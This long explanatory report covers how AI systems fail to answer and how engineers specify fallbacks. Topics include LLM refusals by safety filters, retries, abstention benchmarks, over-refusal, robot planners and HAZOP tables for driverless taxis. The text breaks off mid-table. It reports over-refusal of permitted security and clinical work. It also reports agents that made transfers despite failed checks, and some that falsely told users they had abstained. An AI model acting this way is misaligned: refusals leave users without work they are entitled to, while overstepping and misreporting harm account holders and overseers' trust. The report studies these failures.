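*Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* used GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service to find out from real clinical notes whether emergency patients had been in prison. The service's content filter, which covers hate, sex, violence and self-harm, blocked 3 of 200 notes. The researchers noticed this and omitted those notes. Omitting them is better than recording "no", but the accuracy figures then apply only to notes that pass the filter, and a hospital would still need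 an answer for the three patients whose notes were blocked.

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), which used language models to classify research papers, counted missing or invalid outputs separately from valid labels such as "unclear". Among 14,767 papers, the language field was missing or invalid for 26, which measures failures of the process. Another 304 had a label such as "unclear", which reflects what the model could determine from the papers.

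Checking for refusals doesn't catch a model that answers "no" when it should answer "yes". In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), language models labelled Bengali social media posts and missed, on average, about 37 of the 46 that people had marked as hateful, often because they defaulted to a label such as "No" or "Neutral". These answers were complete and well-formed, so no stop label could have revealed the problem.

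### Why refusals cluster by subject

A safety classifier looks for dangerous subjects, and a note about an overdose can contain much of the same vocabulary as a request for help with one. The chance of a refusal therefore depends on the subject of the note. The overall rate in the hospital example is

0.03 × 10% + 0.97 × 0% = 0.3%,

but at a poisons unit where every note concerns an overdose, the same model would refuse 10%.

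A test on randomly chosen notes can easily miss these refusals. If the hospital tries 200 random notes, only about six will concern overdoses, and there is a 55% chance that the model refuses none of the 200. If it tries 60 overdose notes instead, the chance of seeing no refusal is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. Testers therefore need to choose notes on sensitive subjects deliberately and report a separate refusal rate for each subject.

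Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger four of its five named categories of refusal, including cybersecurity and biology. It charges for refusals in some categories, such as biology, even if the model has produced no text, and explains that its classifiers make few mistakes in those categories. Cybersecurity is not one of them, which suggests that mistaken refusals are more common there.

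In July 2026, an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To analyse the attack, its staff had to submit real attack commands from their logs to commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safety systems blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. Its chief executive told Fortune (2026) that tools must not refuse to examine malicious code during an incident.

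Other defenders have also reported high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it restricts to vetted professionals because its answers could also help attackers. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that the model completed 95% of requests about exploits and similar work in OpenAI's own test.

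Refusals can also cluster by customer. If an account sends many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on all of the account's requests to some models, whatever their subject. OpenAI can also suspend the account's access to its most capable cybersecurity models. If a company doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier, one user's behaviour could cause the whole company to lose access.

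A new model can refuse inputs that the old one answered. *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* compared how people and models rated social features of video scenes. Ratings from the newer GPT-4.1 correlated more closely with people's ratings than those from GPT-4 Turbo did (0.79 versus 0.63). But GPT-4.1 refused to rate videos with sexual material, while GPT-4 Turbo had rated every video. A hospital that upgraded its model for higher average accuracy could likewise lose answers on cases the old model handled.

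### What retries do

Many programs respond to a failure by sending the same request again. Whether this helps depends on the cause:

| Non-answer | Sending the same request again | A change that may help |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout or server error | Often works | Wait before retrying |
| Broken format | May work, because replies vary | Enforce a schema |
| Cut off at the length limit | Likely to fail again | Raise the limit |
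| Empty reply | Doesn't help, according to Anthropic | Add a new message asking the model to continue |
| Block by a safety classifier | Usually fails again, according to Anthropic | Use another model |

Anthropic's statements are advice to developers, and it gives no measurements to support them.

Suppose that 1% of the hospital's calls fail at random and the model always refuses the same 30 overdose notes. About 130 notes then have no answer after the first attempt. Two retries fix practically all the random failures, since the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. The share of notes without an answer falls from 1.3% to 0.3%, but the 30 overdose notes are still unanswered.

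The 30 refusals could instead be random. If each of the 300 overdose notes has an independent 10% chance of refusal on every attempt, retrying the refused notes once reduces the expected number of refusals from 30 to three. The first attempt looks the same in both cases, so engineers have to repeat some requests to tell them apart.

Retries also take time. A program that makes three attempts, each with a 20-second deadline, can wait a minute before it stops trying. Some of the delay may be concentrated in particular subjects, because OpenAI's extra safety checks slow down the requests they examine. If a check doesn't finish before the deadline, the program records a timeout, and a retry may trigger the same check.

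Refusals don't appear in the usual monitoring, which counts error codes. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and the requests that a second model answered, and raising an alert if the two numbers diverge. In the hospital example, the hospital would count 30 refusals and no answers from a second model, and would therefore discover all 30 false entries.

### Non-answers inside agents

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in a series of actions, such as searching the web or sending emails. A non-answer partway through can leave the task unfinished. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, a refusal ends the model's turn and the session goes idle, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, so other software may wait for a result that never comes. Fallback settings don't apply to model calls made by the agent's tools, so each of those calls needs its own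 settings.

A program may treat a pause as the end of a task. When a model uses tools such as web search on Anthropic's servers, the interface stops it after ten rounds by default and returns "pause_turn". The program has to send the reply back before the model can continue. One of Anthropic's code samples treats every reply that doesn't request a tool as final, so a developer who copies it without adding a check for why the model stopped could accept a paused or refused task as finished.

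The order of actions also matters. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were asked to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one. The agents cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and only then told the user that they couldn't complete the request.

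## Do language models and agents abstain at the right times?

Even a program that handles every non-answer correctly depends on the model to give one at the right time. The model has to abstain when it doesn't know the answer or when there isn't one, and it has to refuse the requests its rules forbid without refusing others. These abilities are separate, so a model can be good at one and bad at the other. It can also be bad at both. For example, it might invent a drug dose for a dog without knowing the dog's weight, yet refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process.

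In the position paper *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) argues for scoring safety refusals separately from abstentions for lack of knowledge, because refusals would otherwise distort a test of what a model knows.

### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It sorted the reasons for abstaining into six groups. The examples below are invented, except the one about the dog.

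| Reason to abstain | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Is there life elsewhere in the galaxy? |
| The question assumes something false | Why did Einstein win two Nobel Prizes? |
| The answer may have changed since training | Who is the mayor now? |
| The answer depends on personal taste | Which city is the nicest to live in? |
| The background lacks a needed fact | How much of this drug should my dog get, at 5 mg per kilogram? |
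| The user's meaning is unclear | How tall is the tower? |

The researchers made some exam questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence. A word problem about shopping, for example, might become just "How much money does she have left?"

A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and it was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample. If it misclassified abstentions and other replies at the same rate, a model that abstained on 60% of unanswerable questions would have a measured rate of 57.6%, and one that abstained on 40% would have a measured rate of 42.4%. Such errors make models look more alike than they are but don't change their ranking.

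Models abstained on anywhere from almost none of the unanswerable questions in MediQ, a set of medical questions, to nearly 100% of those in one dataset of known unknowns. Model size made hardly any difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average abstention rate. When models abstained, they were usually right to, so their main fault was answering too often.

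### Does reasoning training make it worse?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in maths and science, where reasoning training had made their answers more accurate. When a problem lacked necessary facts, the reasoning models often invented them and then solved it.

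Letting s1.1 reason for more tokens (word fragments), from 512 up to 4,096, improved its accuracy, while its abstention stayed level or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The written reasoning often expressed doubts that the final answer left out, so a program that stores only the final answer discards the only visible sign of doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that models' internal states reflect whether a problem can be solved, even when their replies don't.

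Two pairs of models are few to average over, as Ravikumar also notes, and both pairs are now old. More recent results point the same way. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, mainly because of four of the six pairs. In the reasoning models, abstention lagged further behind answering. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) found that a GPT-5.4 model planning tasks for a robot abstained less at a higher reasoning level.

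The reward used in training may be part of the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the copies of Tülu 3 that its developers published after each training stage. Abstention fell after the last stage, which rewards answers that software can verify. Ravikumar points out that when developers train a model this way on school maths problems, "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer. He also describes a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues in which training on maths problems, without any tools, made models more likely to call tools they didn't have.

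### Why guessing earns a higher score

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models learn to guess when developers tune them to score well on tests. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so any answer that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine grade this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for "I don't know".

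Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, with 0 points for abstaining. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering has a better expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above the target. This is Chow's rule again, because compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a mistake loses 1/(1 − t), which gives a threshold of t. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

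Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one model abstains and the other guesses, getting four right.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a mistake | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −44 |

Kalai and colleagues want the target written into the question because otherwise no single model is best. If the penalty for a mistake were hidden, a model that answers readily would win when the penalty was small but lose to a more cautious model when it was large. If the question states the target, one model can adjust to each target. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm from a mistake, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the application and the user.

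*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument in *Nature*. OpenAI's website summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer, but that a model can avoid false answers by abstaining.

The proof concerns the best way to score points, so it doesn't establish how much of real models' guessing comes from grading. Tülu 3's results suggest that grading isn't the only cause. Its abstention on questions with missing background dropped sharply in the first stage, when the model was only imitating example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples contained too few such questions.

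Some developers have started to use graded penalties. Ravikumar cites an index with a fixed penalty of 1, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) applies the same idea to training. The model's prompt includes a sentence that conveys the reward for abstaining, which is between 0.2 and 0.8. The test used a sample from AbstentionBench in which 3,678 of 8,220 questions were unanswerable. A model that always abstained would do so on every unanswerable question, but only 45% of its abstentions would be correct.

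### Stopping in mid-reasoning

A model can abstain partway through a long calculation. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, attach a small network to a language model. After every token, this network uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that the final answer will be correct. The software stops the model when that estimate falls below the value of the fallback. If a correct answer is worth 1 and passing the question to a person is worth 0.3, the model stops once its estimated chance of success drops below 30%.

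The tests used two small models, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5, on school maths and competition problems. On the competition problems, Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When it stopped early on 90% of them, it got 64% of the remaining answers right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best fixed-point method.

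Those gains came with many false rejections. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3 would have solved 16 without early stopping. With early stopping, it answered ten and got about six right, so it lost about ten correct answers, or 60%. At least six of those losses were unavoidable because the model answered only ten problems. Qwen2.5 lost about 79% of its correct answers, and almost all of that loss was unavoidable at that coverage.

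Stopping as soon as the estimate falls below the fallback's value can also be premature. Suppose the chance of success is 25%, and the next few lines will show for certain whether the approach works. Stopping now gives the fallback's value, 0.3. Continuing, and stopping only if the approach fails, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475, ignoring the extra computation. Davidov and colleagues call this the option value of waiting. Their mathematical guarantees account for it when comparing their rule with one that decides at a later fixed point.

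The method also assumes that the fallback always has the same value, which the paper lists as something to improve. It needs access to the model's internal state, so a company that only sends requests to a provider's model can't add it.

*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses the same problem and defines abstention very broadly. The language model that judges the replies can count a reply as an abstention even if it only states its assumptions. An agent benchmark described below counts only explicit refusals and requests for clarification. Abstention rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

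### Refusing what the rules allow

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the rules permit. It can't be measured from the overall refusal rate alone. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are forbidden, and a model refuses 18 of those and 49 (5%) of the 980 permitted ones. Its overall refusal rate is only 6.7%, but 49 of its 67 refusals are mistakes.

Suppose that further safety training makes the model refuse all 20 forbidden requests and 10% of the permitted ones. It now refuses two more forbidden requests than before, and 49 more permitted ones. This is an improvement only if answering a forbidden request is at least about 25 times as bad as refusing a permitted one.

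Researchers have built test sets, including XSTest and OR-Bench, to check whether models refuse acceptable requests. Liu and colleagues, who tested the flight-booking agents described earlier, cite both as evidence that safety training leads to such refusals. They also mention FalseReject, which supplies paired examples for training models to tell acceptable requests from unacceptable ones.

No single figure from such a test covers every subject. For example, OpenAI's 95% completion rate for GPT-5.6-Cyber applies only to security work. The remaining 5% would be over-refusal only if OpenAI's rules permitted those requests.

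One possible remedy is a partial answer. Ravikumar describes a study by Suleymanov and colleagues in which software flagged sensitive passages in a model's answer and had the model edit them. The 13 models they tested fell into two groups. GPT-5 rewrote the passages, lengthening its answers by an average of 110 characters, and kept a usefulness score of 8.58 out of 10. Smaller models mostly cut text, shortening their answers by 50–73%. Both approaches reduced the amount of sensitive information revealed, but the shortened answers were often of little use. Readers also may not know that anything is missing if the model doesn't mark its cuts.

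Another remedy is to have the model explain what it would need to answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to follow an abstention with a clarification, and scores the clarification separately. In the dog example, the model would explain that the dose depends on the dog's weight.

Partial answers are harder to score than complete answers or refusals, so Ravikumar limits his proposals to questions with one definite answer.

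### Agents that act first

An agent's mistake can change something outside the conversation. To test whether agents abstain when they should, Liu and colleagues built AgentAbstain, a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in simulated offices, banks and similar settings. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one and abstain from the other. In one pair, the user asks for a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a law. The agent should abstain in the task where a registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one.

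An agent earns credit for a pair only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average.

| Agent | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

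Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 score almost the same on pairs, but an engineer would choose between them based on whether a needless halt or a wrong action does more harm. The averages also suggest that skill at a task doesn't help an agent notice when to stop. If success on the two halves of a pair were unrelated, the average model would get about 0.806 × 0.591 = 48% of pairs right, which is close to the actual figure.

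The agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool (67% of pairs) and worst when two sources contradicted each other (28%). They were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than older ones, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining.

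Liu and colleagues sorted the runs in which the agent should have abstained by what it did and what it told the user.

| Action | Message to the user | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | Refused or asked for clarification | 59.9% |
| Held back | Gave no refusal | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | Gave no refusal | 19.7% |
| Went ahead | Claimed to have abstained | 2.6% |

The second row is a silent omission. Nothing harmful has happened, but the user doesn't know the task is unfinished. The last row, which covers 115 runs, is the most dangerous because the user is falsely assured that nothing was done. This happened in about 10% of GPT-5.1's runs on tasks that change something, and about 9% of GPT-5.2's.

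Some agents noticed the problem only after acting, while others noticed it beforehand and acted anyway. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required check was unavailable, then made a $500 transfer. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. In tasks where the problem emerged partway through, 74% of the failures occurred after a tool had shown the agent the problem. Better information wouldn't have prevented those failures, but a rule in the software that blocks the transfer until the check has succeeded might.

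These figures are somewhat uncertain. Each model tried each task only once. A language model wrote the tasks, although three reviewers rated 94–98% of a sample as well designed. GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, also judged the replies.

Agents can also withhold legitimate actions because of false warnings in material they read, as Xiao found in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026).

### Robots, and what a count of abstentions leaves out

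Yeke and colleagues tested models that turn a camera image and a spoken-style instruction into a plan for a robot arm. They generated 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Some refer to an object that isn't there, some are physically impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, and some are ambiguous, such as "move the wooden block" when there are several.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of them, and a Google model designed for robots abstained on 16.5%. Across all the models, the abstention rate was 41.3% for missing objects but only 2.6% for ambiguous ones. Yeke and colleagues also sorted GPT-5.4's failures. In the largest group, with 964 cases, the model picked one of several possible objects without asking. In another 430 cases, it invented an object.

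Only some guesses of this kind are serious errors. Taking the nearest object may be better than asking when someone is stacking identical blocks, but not when the objects are bottles of medicine. The benchmark counts both guesses as failures to abstain.

Telling the models they were allowed to abstain made them do so far more often. On 1,000 of the instructions, a prompt with an explicit policy and examples raised the abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6% for the robot model, and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The models still tried to carry out the other 64 and 114 instructions, respectively.

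It is unclear whether the prompt made the robots more useful, because every instruction in the test calls for abstention. A robot that never moved would score 100%. If 50 of 1,000 instructions in a real kitchen were faulty, the prompt would prevent about 38 wrong actions at the rates above. But if it also made the robot decline 10% of the 950 good instructions, 95 tasks would go undone, and the benchmark score would not change.

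Paired tasks like those in AgentAbstain fix part of this, since needless abstentions lower the score. But an agent can still fail the first task of a pair either because it was too cautious or because it couldn't do the task, and the score alone doesn't show which.

A count of abstentions also ignores the state in which the robot or agent stops. Suppose a robot is carrying a pan of hot oil when it detects that its instruction is ambiguous. It abstains whether it puts the pan down and asks or freezes with the pan over someone's arm. To tell these apart, a test has to record where the pan ends up, whether anyone receives the robot's question, and how long the robot waits for a reply.

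## How should missing outputs and fallbacks be specified?

A kitchen robot's designers can decide in advance where it should put down a pan of hot oil when an instruction is unclear, and how long it should wait for a reply. To make such decisions for a whole system, engineers need a list of the ways an answer can be missing and the consequences of each, which a HAZOP study can produce.

Molloy and McDermid record their analysis in a table with columns for the function, parameter, guideword, deviation, hazard, situation, consequences, causes and derived safety requirements. A derived safety requirement either makes a cause less likely or reduces the harm. They list the consequences separately for each kind of road because the same failure can have different consequences on different roads. If a camera doesn't recognise the lane markings, a car on a motorway may drive across lanes of traffic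 going the same way, but on an ordinary main road it may drive into oncoming traffic.

Those columns don't cover how the system would notice the deviation or what it would do next. For a missing output, both matter.

### A worked HAZOP table

This example is an invented fleet of driverless taxis. In each taxi, a pedestrian detector processes ten camera images per second and sends the results to the emergency braking software. A lidar checks the taxi's path separately. The last row covers the hospital program from an earlier example, which uses a language model to find drug reactions in clinical notes.

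| Deviation and guideword | Situation | Cause | Consequence | How the system notices | Fallback | Derived requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared abstention ("no") | 50 km/h on a city street, with a shape at the kerb | A parked van half hides the shape | If the software reads "no answer" as "nobody there", the taxi doesn't slow down | The message contains "no answer" and a location | Slow down, and brake if lidar finds anything in the path | The detector reports "no answer" separately from "nothing found" |
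| Silent omission ("no") | The same street at night, with a pedestrian crossing | The detector forms no box, or a filter deletes it | The taxi drives on towards the pedestrian | Lidar finds an object that is not in the detector's list | Brake for the object without waiting for a class | A separate sensor checks the whole path |
| Late output ("late") | A crowded crossing | The detector is slower when it finds many people | Braking starts late | The result arrives after its deadline | Brake for any late detections, and treat the rest of the path as unchecked | Each result carries the time of its image, and the software enforces a deadline |
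| Many abstentions at once ("more") | Sixty taxis driving west at sunset | Low sun dazzles all their cameras | Taxis block the streets, and remote operators fall behind | The control centre counts abstentions by area | Drive slowly to a parking place, and send no more taxis into the area | The fallback works for sixty taxis at once |
| Refusal by a language model ("no") | A note about an overdose | A safety classifier blocks the request | The database records "no reactions" | The program checks why the model stopped | Store "not assessed" and send the note to a pharmacist | The program stores "none" only if the model completed an answer |

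The guideword "no" produces both a declared abstention and a silent omission. They need separate rows because a fallback can start only after something detects the missing output, and only the lidar check can detect a silent omission. Suppose the detector silently misses 2% of pedestrians in the taxi's path and the lidar check catches 90% of those. The taxi then misses 0.2%. If heavy rain reduces the lidar check's catch rate to 50%, the taxi misses 1%, even if the detector is no worse than before. A team that can't name anything that would detect an omission should write "nothing" in that column, then add a check or make the omission rarer.

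HAZOP teams can easily overlook "many abstentions at once" because they usually study one flow at a time. Here, "more" applies to the number of abstentions across the fleet. A team that considered only one taxi would probably conclude that calling an operator was an adequate fallback.

The language-model row needs no new columns, but the time available is very different. A note can perhaps wait until a pharmacist is free, so the hospital can use a person as the fallback. The taxi can't do this because its braking software has only about half a second.

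A complete table would be much longer. Four deviations in six situations already make 24 rows. Molloy and McDermid warn of a "combinatorial explosion" and suggest modelling the system at a suitable level of detail and noting when a guideword only repeats earlier results.

### From the table to a specification

The same pedestrian could cause a declared abstention or a silent omission, depending on what the detector reports. A specification therefore has to define at least three values for each part of the path: "pedestrian", "nothing found" and "no answer". It should also make "no answer" the starting value, because if the software fills every new message with "nothing found" and crashes before updating it, the taxi receives a false all-clear.

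A detector that has crashed can't report "no answer". Engineers cover this case with a heartbeat, a short message a component sends at fixed intervals to show it is still running. If the detector sends one every 100 ms and the braking software raises an alarm after two are missing, the alarm comes within about 200 ms of a crash. At 50 km/h, the taxi travels 2.8 metres in that time. A heartbeat doesn't show that the detector is working on new images, so the specification also needs a deadline measured from when the camera took each image.

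The default action has to depend on the situation, since stopping may be right on a quiet street but wrong on a railway crossing. The detector's developers can't choose this action alone, because it depends on the whole vehicle and where it drives. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) assigns such decisions to a "safe operating concept", which describes how the whole system should stay safe in normal and abnormal conditions, including after a failure such as a lost connection. The concept also has to cover how the system safely enters and leaves the conditions it was designed for.

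Even a sensible default can act too slowly. Braking gently from 50 to 20 km/h at 3 m/s² takes 2.8 seconds and 27 metres, so it wouldn't protect someone standing 25 metres ahead. The specification needs a separate rule for an object that is already in the path.

It also needs limits on how often the detector may abstain, both overall and in critical situations, because abstentions can cluster, as the hospital's refusals did. If 3% of images show pedestrian crossings, a detector that abstains on 20% of them and 0.4% of the rest still meets a 1% overall limit.

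A limit on abstentions can encourage developers to replace "no answer" with "nothing found", so the specification has to limit silent omissions too. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows how to derive numerical requirements for a learned component from system-level hazards. It combines HAZOP with fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes and their probabilities. Its reliability measure for classifiers is the probability of misclassifying a random input. An abstention is not a misclassification, so a team using this measure would need a separate limit for missing answers.

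A fallback that is acceptable for ten seconds may not be acceptable for an hour. If driving without the camera is 20 times as risky as normal driving, a self-driving taxi that does it 1% of the time increases its total risk by 19% (0.99 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19). At 5% of the time, the risk almost doubles. The specification should therefore limit both the length of each fallback and its share of total driving time, and state what the taxi does when the time runs out.

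A fallback can run out of capacity when many taxis need it at once, as the sixty do in the table's sunset row. If ten operators each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 20 taxis a minute, and the last of the sixty waits three minutes for an answer. If only 25 parking places are free nearby, 35 taxis would have to stop somewhere else. Engineers need to check that every resource the fallback uses has enough capacity, including any computer or wireless network that the taxis share.

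The taxi needs separate conditions for returning to normal driving. If one good image were enough, it might speed up and slow down every few seconds in flickering sunlight. Suppose instead that the detector has to give 20 answers in a row, which takes two seconds. If it answers each image with probability 0.5, independently of the others, a given run of 20 images has about a one in a million chance of passing. At 0.9 the chance is 12%, and at 0.99 it is 82%. The taxi also has to check the area around it again before it moves off, because someone may have walked up to it while the detector was giving no answers.

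Engineers have to test the fallback, because one that a taxi uses once a month could be broken for weeks before anyone noticed. They can delete detections from recorded drives, delay messages, cover a camera, or simulate sixty requests in one minute. If 300 independent tests produce no failure, the engineers can be 95% confident that the fallback fails in less than about 1% of such cases. The tests should include conditions that could disable both the detector and the fallback, such as heavy rain.

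### Three sample requirements

All the numbers in these requirements are illustrative.

1. For every image, the detector must report "pedestrian", "nothing found" or "no answer" for each part of the taxi's path. If the report doesn't reach the braking software within 200 ms of the camera taking the image, the software must treat the whole path as "no answer".
2. The detector may report "no answer" for the path in at most 1% of all images and in at most 0.5% of images taken within 30 metres of a pedestrian crossing. It may report "nothing found" for at most 0.1% of the pedestrians who are in the path and within 30 metres.
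3. If the path stays at "no answer" for 300 ms on a city street, the taxi must slow to 20 km/h or less, with lidar braking still active. After 60 seconds, it must park, or stop in its lane if no parking place is free. It may return to normal speed only after 20 consecutive images without a "no answer". This must work when 60 taxis in one area enter the fallback within the same minute.

The 200 ms deadline comes from the earlier example of a pedestrian 25 metres ahead. The 20 km/h limit lets the taxi stop within about five metres, allowing 0.2 seconds to process a lidar scan and 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond.

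The second requirement would take a lot of testing. To support the 0.5% limit with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 600 independent images near crossings with no abstentions. For the 0.1% limit, they would need about 3,000 pedestrians with no silent omissions. Consecutive images of the same person are not independent, so a long recording at one crossing wouldn't be enough.

The third requirement covers only city streets. Stopping in the lane after 60 seconds could be disastrous on a railway crossing, so the engineers would have to write another version for crossings. With ten operators, only 20 of the 60 taxis would get a reply within the minute, so the other 40 must be able to park or stop without one.

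### What published methods leave open

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* presents HILLS, a method that applies HAZOP at three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned component, and the inside of the model. Qi and colleagues added guidewords for the two lower levels, such as "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). They demonstrated the method on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock.

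One of their deviations is "no action" in the flow from the camera to the classifier. If the camera briefly sends no data, the vehicle takes no action and the current can push it off course. The remedies they suggest include an acoustic guidance system, a route planned in advance, and keeping the maximum safe distance when uncertain. For a permanent loss of data, they list running short of power as the hazard and a health monitor that checks for blank images as the remedy.

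The analysis can also link a missing output to causes at other levels. For example, Qi and colleagues ask whether "no localisation" at the development level is causally connected to "no action" at the system level, because both use the guideword "no". They acknowledge that this works only if experts choose the same guideword for related problems.

The HILLS tables have columns for the node (the part under study), deviation, hazard, cause and mitigation. A health monitor can appear as a mitigation, but there is no column for how the vehicle notices each deviation, how long a fallback may last or when normal operation may resume. With no time limit, the vehicle in the underwater example might avoid a collision by keeping its distance from the dock but use up its battery. A brief loss of data would then have caused the power shortage listed elsewhere in the table.

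The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) comes closer to a specification. Engineers predict the wrong outputs a model may produce and record them in an "erroneous behaviour log". They then have to show that the system would detect any such behaviour that could violate a safety requirement and respond acceptably, for example with a redundant component or safe degraded operation. They also test the system in realistic scenarios, in simulation, with real hardware, or in the background while another system stays in control.

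The guidance gives two examples for pedestrian detection. In one, the system ignores brief gaps in the detection of a known pedestrian, because people don't suddenly disappear. In the other, it decides by majority vote over several images, like the earlier tracking rule of three hits in five. If the detector finds a pedestrian in each image with probability 0.8, independently of the others, a majority vote over five images finds about 94% of pedestrians.

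The guidance requires an acceptable response but leaves its details to the engineers. The claims about monitoring and response set no maximum duration for degraded operation, no limit on abstentions and no conditions for resuming. The example of brief gaps mentions only "a small number of frames". Five frames would last half a second, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about seven metres.

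Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS when they wrote the safety case for SMIRK. The process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, but it doesn't prescribe a particular fallback. SMIRK relies on the driver after a false rejection, so a driverless taxi with the same detector would need a different fallback.

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) apply AMLAS to a road-sign detector. A missed stop sign could lead a car to enter a junction at speed. They also note that the car's database can hold only a limited number of detected objects, so the software has to merge or discard some. An analyst could add this as a cause in the silent-omission row. They focus mainly on traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models, so a team would have to adapt the method for the hospital program.

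Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) instead describe a safety monitor with three kinds of guard, in templates for safety cases that the safety consultancy Adelard produced for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. An environment guard checks whether conditions match those the system was designed for. A health guard checks the model, for instance by slightly changing the input and seeing whether the output changes. A behaviour guard checks whether values stay within a permitted range.

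When a guard detects a problem, the system takes a recovery action. Bloomfield and colleagues list four examples: correcting the course, continuing with reduced speed or capability, halting temporarily, and aborting. They don't develop this part of the safety case further, because conventional software carries out the recovery and engineers can use established methods to show that it works.

Those methods can show that a halt command stops the vehicle, but not whether halting is the right action in a particular place, or for how long. The templates' list of challenges suggests that this choice is difficult. It includes guards that intervene too readily and make the wider system unsafe, guards that take too long, and guards that fail for the same reason as the sensor they check. An attacker could also trigger the guards to force the system into a degraded mode. The template's scope excludes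 how a person takes over when a guard fails, although Bloomfield and colleagues consider this important.

### Comparing fallbacks after a blocked command

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of recovery action can matter, using a simulated robot arm that carries objects past a charged battery cell. A metal object can cause a short circuit if it comes close to both terminals at once. A learned model controls the arm, and a separate filter blocks any command that would bring the object too close.

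Cao and colleagues compared four fallbacks for blocked commands. Holding cancels the movement. Retreat moves the object away from the terminals. Barrier projection calculates a small correction that keeps the movement close to the original command. Sampled search tries a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the command. They ran 192 simulations of each fallback with each of three versions of the blocking rule. The ranges below cover all three versions.

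| Fallback | Runs with a hazard | Runs that completed the task | Control steps with a blocked command |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 26.9% | 44.8% | None |
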